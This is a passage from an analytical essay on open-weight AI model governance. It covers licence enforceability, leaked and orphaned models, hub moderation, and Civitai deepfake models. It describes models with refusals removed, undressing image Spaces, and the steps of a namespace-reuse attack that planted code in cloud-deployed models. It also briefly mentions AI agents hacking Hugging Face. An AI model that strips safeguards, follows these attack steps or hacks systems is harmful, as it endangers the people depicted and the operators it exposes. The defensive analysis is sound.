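Henderson and Lemley (2025) make the most detailed case against these licences in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They argue that developers probably have no copyright in model weights. American copyright protects human expression, but an automated training process sets the individual weights. Copyright also excludes methods of operation, and the weights are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

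Developers can point out that courts protect ordinary software, which is also a string of numbers in its final form. Henderson and Lemley reply that a programmer wrote the code from which a computer produced those numbers, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

Developers could instead claim copyright in the training data as a collection, but they usually own little of that data, and gathering whatever is available online takes little creativity. Many developers are also defending lawsuits from writers and artists, so they would not want to argue that a model contains the works it learned from. Copyright probably does protect the software that comes with a model, but operators can run the weights with other software.

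The lack of copyright matters because copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Someone who clicked "I Accept" on Meta's site has probably made a contract with Meta, but someone who got the same file from a stranger, with no terms attached, probably hasn't. The Gemma terms are written to cover the model "regardless of the source", but they can't bind a person who never agreed to them.

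Even people who agreed to a licence may have a defence, because federal copyright law can override a contract that tries to recreate rights Congress chose not to grant. In 2024 a federal judge in California used this reasoning against X, the social media company, which had tried to use its terms to stop another company from collecting and selling public posts that X didn't own. Courts elsewhere in the United States are more willing to enforce such contracts.

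Henderson and Lemley think a ban on harmful uses is more likely to be enforceable than a ban on building competing models. A rule against impersonating people, for example, protects privacy and doesn't simply control copying. By the same logic, courts might enforce a ban on defamation but might be less willing to enforce a general duty to delete or replace a file. Even if copyright did cover the weights, American courts distinguish conditions tied directly to the copyright permission from other promises, which a developer can enforce only as a contract. A duty to use the latest version looks like one of those other promises.

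Laws against hacking are unlikely to help enforce licence terms. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main American anti-hacking law, so that breaking a website's rules isn't enough to violate it. The Copyright Office has also said that getting around a model's guardrails doesn't count as breaking a digital lock.

This analysis is mainly about American law, though Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise similar doubts about copyright in weights under Canadian and European Union law. When they wrote, no court had tested whether an open model's licence is enforceable, so they describe enforceability as uncertain and don't rule it out.

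### What developers have done

In March 2023, after unofficial copies of its first Llama model appeared online, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites hosting them, including GitHub. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, even where misuse was obvious. For example, image model licences commonly ban sexual images of people who haven't consented, and many people have used the models to make such images.

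In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies that had adapted open models to produce such images. The case relied on California's law against unfair and unlawful business practices, so the city didn't need to own the models or have a contract with anyone.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the country's military, had used an older Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta's policy forbade military use. The company replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant given China's own spending on AI. Days later, Meta made Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors.

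In that case Meta didn't have to discover the breach or trace the people responsible, because the researchers had described the work in a paper under their own names. Meta still had little prospect of a remedy. A Chinese military institute has no obvious reason to obey a Californian court, and if the court had ordered it to delete the model, nobody could have checked that it had.

Developers also have reasons not to sue people they can reach. Many trained their models on other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. Henderson and Lemley suggest this would make these developers unsympathetic in court. If they lost, the ruling could undermine everyone's terms, and if they won, website owners could use the precedent against them.

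### The case for unenforced terms

Defenders of these licences say the terms can work without a lawsuit. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide from the group behind the responsible-AI licences, leaves enforcement to each developer but argues that the restrictions deter misuse because a developer could always decide to enforce them. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat of enforcement can work surprisingly well, at least on people who read the terms and have something to lose.

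*CreativeML Open RAIL-M* forbids using a model to give medical advice, and a lawyer writing for Sonar thinks hospitals will probably take notice because they employ people to check licence terms. The lawyer says the licence's ban on harassment is likely to be "completely ineffective", because serial harassers don't read licences. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argues more broadly that use restrictions don't work.

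Licence restrictions plausibly deter large companies, but there is little evidence of how much misuse this prevents. They would also make a hospital with careful doctors and a good safeguard classifier give up a useful tool, while a harasser would ignore them and keep using the model. The RAIL Initiative says that someone with a harmless but forbidden use can ask the developer for permission, but this works only while the developer still responds to requests.

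Mitchell thinks these licences could be much stronger. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* requires people to pass on the use restrictions as an "enforceable" term but doesn't make clear who may enforce it. Suppose one company releases a model, a second improves it and someone uses the improved version to harass another person. It is unclear whether the first company can sue the harasser, whether the second has to, or whether the victim can. A clearer licence could let victims sue, and require distributors to enforce the terms and report suspected violations to the original developer.

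A right for victims would give the councillor a claim under the licence, but the councillor may already be able to sue the news site for defamation. A duty to report problems could do more to correct flaws, especially if anyone distributing a derivative also had to name the original model and pass on its developer's warnings. This would burden operators much less than an update clause, and willing ones would learn about flaws they might otherwise never hear of.

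### Terms that disappear from derivatives

Pass-on clauses fail if people ignore them, and many do. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models and derivatives under different licences, even when the original terms forbid it. Laufer and colleagues also found that licences on Hugging Face shifted from restrictive commercial terms towards more open ones as people made derivatives, often in violation of the original terms.

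If someone fine-tunes Llama 4, labels the result Apache 2.0 and uploads it, Meta may have a claim against that person for changing the label. But a company that builds a product on the uploaded model never agreed to Meta's terms, so without a copyright in the weights Meta probably has no claim against the company. The false label can do harm even if nobody enforces the licence, because a company that does not know its model came from Llama would miss any warning from Meta about a flaw.

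### The move to permissive licences

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026, the first Gemma models with a standard open-source licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says developers wanted autonomy, control over where they run the models, and clarity about their rights without "prescriptive terms of service". DeepSeek, Alibaba and IBM were already using permissive licences.

The main power to correct flaws that Google gave up was the power to terminate someone's licence and demand deletion. That threat might have worked on a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, such as the news site. The loss was otherwise limited, because Google had dropped the duty to update two years earlier and its right to restrict use remotely had no effect on private copies.

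Google also loses control over models built on Gemma. Willison (2026) describes Ornith-1.0, a family of coding models that the company DeepReinforce built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 and released under the MIT licence. Under the older Gemma terms, DeepReinforce would have had to attach Google's use restrictions to any Ornith model built on Gemma. If Ornith inherits a flaw from Gemma 4, Google can now only ask DeepReinforce to fix it.

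In return, researchers can test the model without worrying that an experiment counts as a forbidden use. Operators know they may keep an old version or repair it themselves. People who make derivatives also have less reason to hide where their models came from, which could make them easier to find when a correction is ready.

Even without a licence term, developers can influence which version people use by changing what they offer for download. Meta, for example, no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its own download page and directs people to Llama 3.3 70B as a better replacement. This steers new users to the later model, but existing users can ignore it.

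Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. A law can bind an operator who never accepted a licence, and a public authority can enforce it even if the developer does not want to act. The EU's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material works this way.

Some laws, however, depend on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires the developers it covers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to make licensees keep the labelling working. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. Apache 2.0 has no labelling condition and grants an irrevocable copyright permission, so a developer covered by the Act would probably need to add a separate agreement. The developer would have the same trouble finding people who break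 that agreement.

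## Models with no identifiable or responsive maintainer

Corrected versions, withdrawals and licence claims all depend on a developer who is willing to act, and some models don't have one. An orphaned model is one that people still use but that has no identifiable or responsive maintainer. Someone who finds a flaw in an orphaned model has to look for another person who can address it.

### How models become orphans

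A model's uploader may have deleted their account. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), the company tries to delete that person's repositories within 90 days but leaves copies made by other users. In other cases the account still exists, but the team behind it has disbanded. A pseudonymous uploader may stop answering messages, and nobody can then trace them.

Leaked weights have a known developer, but someone else published them. People who re-upload a removed model often can't repair it. A derivative can also have no identifiable or responsive maintainer even though the developer of the model it was made from is still active.

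| Case | Who could fix it | Who could warn its users | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted account | Anyone with a copy, under a new name | Hosting companies that still offer it | Whoever hosts the remaining copies |
| Disbanded team | A former member who can still log in | That person, or anyone who posts on the model's page | The former member or the hub |
| Pseudonymous uploader | The uploader | The uploader, or anyone who posts on the page | The uploader or the hub |
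| Leaked weights | The original developer, though it may not want to | The original developer | The hub, perhaps at the developer's request |
| Re-upload of a removed model | The original developer, if the re-uploader adopts its correction | The re-uploader or the original developer | The re-uploader or the hub |
| Unmaintained derivative | An outsider who can repeat the fine-tuning on a corrected base | The base model's developer, if it knows of the derivative | The hub |

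A pseudonymous uploader can actively maintain a model and still not help fix its flaws. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an uploader called Audnai, who publishes models with their refusals removed and had updated one of them a few days earlier. Audnai advertises that another refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

### What a hub can do about a report

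Hugging Face's *Moderation* guide says that users can report a repository from a menu on its page and give a reason, such as an ethical problem, a legal problem or a model that doesn't work. The report opens a public discussion, which suits a problem like a broken chat template, but a woman whose face a model reproduces may not want to draw attention to the model. She can write privately to safety@huggingface.co, an address a company spokesperson gave in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

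After reviewing a report, Hugging Face may label the content, make it less prominent, disable or remove it, restrict interactions, close the account, or ask the uploader to change the content. This comes from a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record of the company's rules last checked in October 2026.

Hugging Face prefers to approach the uploader first. *Announcing our new Community Policy* emphasises "collaborative resolutions" between users and the people who run repositories. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a message from the staff member no-mad gives an example. After a private report, Hugging Face flagged a page that displayed users' images, let the owner keep editing it, and offered to reinstate it once the owner had removed the offending images or added guardrails. This approach is reasonable when the owner replies, but when the owner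 has gone, someone at the hub has to decide whether to leave the page alone or disable it.

Labelling a repository doesn't require the owner's help, but it achieves little. Hugging Face shows visitors a warning when they open a repository labelled "not for all audiences", but they can click through it or turn such warnings off.

Gating a model is a stronger measure, because users have to accept conditions before they can download the files. Audnai has gated a model. If a hub gated an orphaned model, automated downloads would fail until somebody accepted the conditions, which could include a description of the flaw. Hugging Face's published list of actions, which is not exhaustive, doesn't include gating a model itself or blocking re-uploads.

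Copyright owners can also send a takedown notice to dmca@huggingface.co. If the uploader contests it, the owner has 14 US business days to take legal action. This process could help the developer of leaked weights, although it's doubtful that American copyright covers weights. It doesn't help an outsider who has found a flaw but doesn't own the copyright.

GitHub's rule on sexual images made without consent is easier to apply to a model file than Hugging Face's. GitHub, which mainly hosts code, bans projects that are designed for making sexual images of people without their consent, or that promote or suggest this use, and it considers how a project is configured and marketed. Hugging Face bans sexual content "created without explicit consent", so an uploader could argue that a model is not itself sexual content. But GitHub's rule is easy to evade where it depends on marketing, because an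 uploader can give the model an innocuous name.

Hugging Face bans models designed for hacking but enforces the rule unevenly. In early October 2026 it removed a model that Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found other models on the site advertised for the same purpose, including one whose makers said it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed only the first. In July the site had more than 6,500 models tagged as having no safeguards. Many probably don't break the rule, since removing a model's refusals doesn't show that someone built it for attacks.

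### Abandoned account names

On Hugging Face, a model's full name consists of the account name and the model's own name, and many programs use it to download the model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study for Unit 42, found that after someone deleted an account, anyone else could register the account name. The new owner could then upload different files under the old model's full name, and programs that used that name would download the new files.

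In one invented example, a company called DentalAI has a model that finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that download the model stop working, so their owners at least learn that something has changed. The risk is less visible if another company first buys DentalAI and takes over its models. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working. Once DentalAI deletes its old account, an attacker can register the name, which breaks the redirect. Clinics that never changed their software then start receiving the attacker's model.

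Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services. They found several Hugging Face models that Google's Vertex AI offered for direct use even though their authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computer. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They later removed the harmful code from both models. They also found thousands of public code repositories, including some well-known projects, that referred to names an attacker could register.

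Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for orphaned models and prevents customers from deploying the ones it finds. They also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face, but when they published in September 2025, they said the risk still existed. They describe no case of a criminal using the method.

Operators can protect themselves by pinning the model to an exact version, using an identifier derived from the repository's contents. If the attacker's repository doesn't contain that version, the download fails. Pinning usually has the drawback of missing later corrections, but this hardly matters for an orphaned model. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that operators of sensitive systems scan the model and keep their own copy.

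Hugging Face could remove most of the danger by never reissuing the name of a deleted account that had published a model. Some people would be unable to use a name they wanted, which seems a minor drawback.

### The Miqu leak

On 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the model miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, according to TechBriefly (2024). An anonymous user posted a link to it on the message board 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that people who tried the model found it matched or beat the best open model from the French company Mistral.

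Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms ‘leak’ of new open source AI model* quotes him blaming an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2. Dataconomy found it interesting that Mistral made no demands about the leak.

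Users argued about the leak through Hugging Face's reporting system, where public discussion lets a model's admirers answer a complaint before any staff member does. Another user had converted the model to safetensors format and re-uploaded it. In a report on that page titled *Ethical issue(s)*, BarraHome wrote that the model was stolen from Mistral and that "this can't be allowed to happen", then closed the report the same day, 7 February. The files stayed up. A report on the original page, also titled *Ethical issue(s)*, drew a long reply that compared removing a leaked model to unseeing a spoiler and praised keeping it online as a statement.

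Mistral's restraint was sensible because the model was old and many people had already copied it. Takedown notices might have drawn more attention to it, and Meta had given up trying to take down its first Llama model a year earlier. But if someone had then found a dangerous flaw in Miqu, it is unclear who would have fixed it. The uploader was anonymous and probably couldn't retrain the model. Mistral could correct the version it ran for customers, but publishing a repaired Miqu would have meant officially releasing a model it had never chosen to release. If the flaw came from Llama 2, a report to Meta might have helped people running Llama 2 itself.

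The watermark might have helped Mistral work out which customer leaked the file. It did nothing for the people running copies.

### Models removed from Civitai

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, was the main source of models that imitate particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted more than 34,000 of them on Civitai and Hugging Face, the overwhelming majority on Civitai. Most are small adapters that make an image generator produce one person's face and body.

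In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. It cited pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 of these models. But Civitai had given uploaders a short period before the removal, and its users had started organising an archive on the chat service Discord even earlier.

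By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. That is about a tenth of the number Civitai deleted, though both figures are minimums. Many had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users went instead to a separate website, where they could enter a model's old name, its old address or its hash and get a link to the copy.

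Hugging Face did not reply to 404 Media. More than a week later, Transformer found the models still online, along with a sexual model of an actress that produced a teenage-looking likeness of her. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had reviewed, and by 24 July the company had removed some but not all of them. Those left up included a video model whose description referred to a film released when the actress was 15. Hugging Face had not banned the few accounts responsible for most of the uploads, and Transformer quickly found more models from the same people.

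Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, which 404 Media used to find the copies. Hugging Face could have used the same list to remove every exact copy at once and reject new ones. Altered files would get past the check, but the archivists would have to record a new hash for each one. Closing the accounts of the most prolific uploaders would also have been quicker than waiting for journalists to send the copies' addresses.

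Civitai's ban still made the models harder to find for people who didn't know about the archive. The ban also covered some harmless uses, since the archive included two models of Vladimir Putin that someone might want for satire.

### When the hub runs the model

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the demonstrations that let people use a model in a browser. Many run on the company's own servers, so disabling one stops people from using the model there. People who rely on Spaces often can't run a model themselves.

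In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined popular Spaces that generate images or video. They used a language model to read each Space's code and found that only 3% checked the output and none checked the user's prompt or picture. They also gave an AI-generated picture of a person to nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces, and seven produced an undressed version.

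They then set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture and 6.7% involved a minor. These figures may be inaccurate because a language model sorted the requests, the researchers checked only a sample, and people whose requests failed may have reworded them and tried again. Even so, the figures suggest that much of the demand comes from people who want a free service and might not install a model themselves.

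US senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about these findings in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) on 30 July. She asked how people could notify the company that someone had used a hosted tool to make intimate images of them, and how many tools it had removed. According to the letter, Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Even if that is true, Hugging Face could require a check on image-editing Spaces before they appear in search results, since most of the risk Bouchaud and Semenzin measured comes from that category.

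### What else a finder can do

If the orphaned model is a derivative and its base model has the same flaw, the finder can report the flaw to the base model's developer, but the orphaned model will remain unfixed.

The finder can also publish an advisory that lists the hashes of the affected files. Hashes matter more for orphaned models, whose names are less reliable. Two people may download different files under the same abandoned name, and the archived Civitai models include identical files under different names.

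Someone with the necessary skill can maintain a repaired fork, a separate version of the model under a new name. The original licence has to allow this, as Apache 2.0 and MIT do. Leaked weights usually come with no licence from their developer, so a company may not want to use a fork of them. People running the old model also have no particular reason to notice the fork.

A hub could redirect the abandoned name to the adopted fork, as Hugging Face already does when an owner transfers a model. Programs that download the latest version by name would then receive the repair without their owners having to do anything. Attackers who reuse a model's name exploit the same automatic downloads, so the hub would have to be careful about whom it trusted. Before starting the redirect, it could try to contact the former owner, announce the change on the model's page for a month, and let people compare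 the files.

Hosting companies and cloud catalogues are often the best places to report a flaw, because they know which of their customers use the model. Google's daily scan protects Vertex AI customers even when nobody can find a model's author. A company could similarly disable a flawed model that has no maintainer, or add a safeguard classifier to it.

When a model produces illegal images, the finder should report it to the police as well as the hub. The police can investigate a person who shares such images even if the model's uploader is anonymous, but uploading the model may be legal in some places. When Transformer published its article in 2025, sharing sexual images of people without their consent was illegal in the United States and the United Kingdom, but neither had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them. The EU's ban on AI systems that produce such images had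 not yet taken effect. Nobody should generate a sexual image of a child to prove that a model can make one, because doing so may itself be a crime. The model's name, address, hash and description are enough for a first report.

### Verified uploaders and anonymous ones

A hub could verify people's identities before they publish a model. It would then have someone to contact about a flaw, and people it banned would find it harder to return under another name. This would have helped against the handful of accounts that moved Civitai's models to Hugging Face. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that it doesn't help to have such models available to everyone. Verification might discourage some of the people who make them available.

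Some people have good reasons to publish models anonymously. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that Hugging Face had taken down models that imitated the Chinese president singing, while leaving up similar models of Joe Biden. Someone in China who made one of the Xi models could be in serious danger if the authorities learned their name. Hugging Face could keep names private, but a government could demand them or a hacker could steal them. Theft is plausible because AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

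Verifying uploaders also doesn't ensure that they will answer messages. A known company can disband its team or delete its account, and most of the orphaned models in the table above could have had a verified uploader at the start. A hub with 18 million users (Axios, *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026) would also put a lot of effort into checking people who will never publish anything important.

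It would be better to require a working contact address from everyone who publishes a model, and let them use a pseudonym. The hub could send a message to that address once a year and mark the model as unmaintained if nobody replied. Operators could then see that a correction was unlikely, and services such as Vertex AI could stop offering the model before somebody found a flaw in it. The hub could require proof of identity only where impersonation or abuse does the most damage, such as when someone takes over an abandoned name or publishes a model that reproduces a real person's body.
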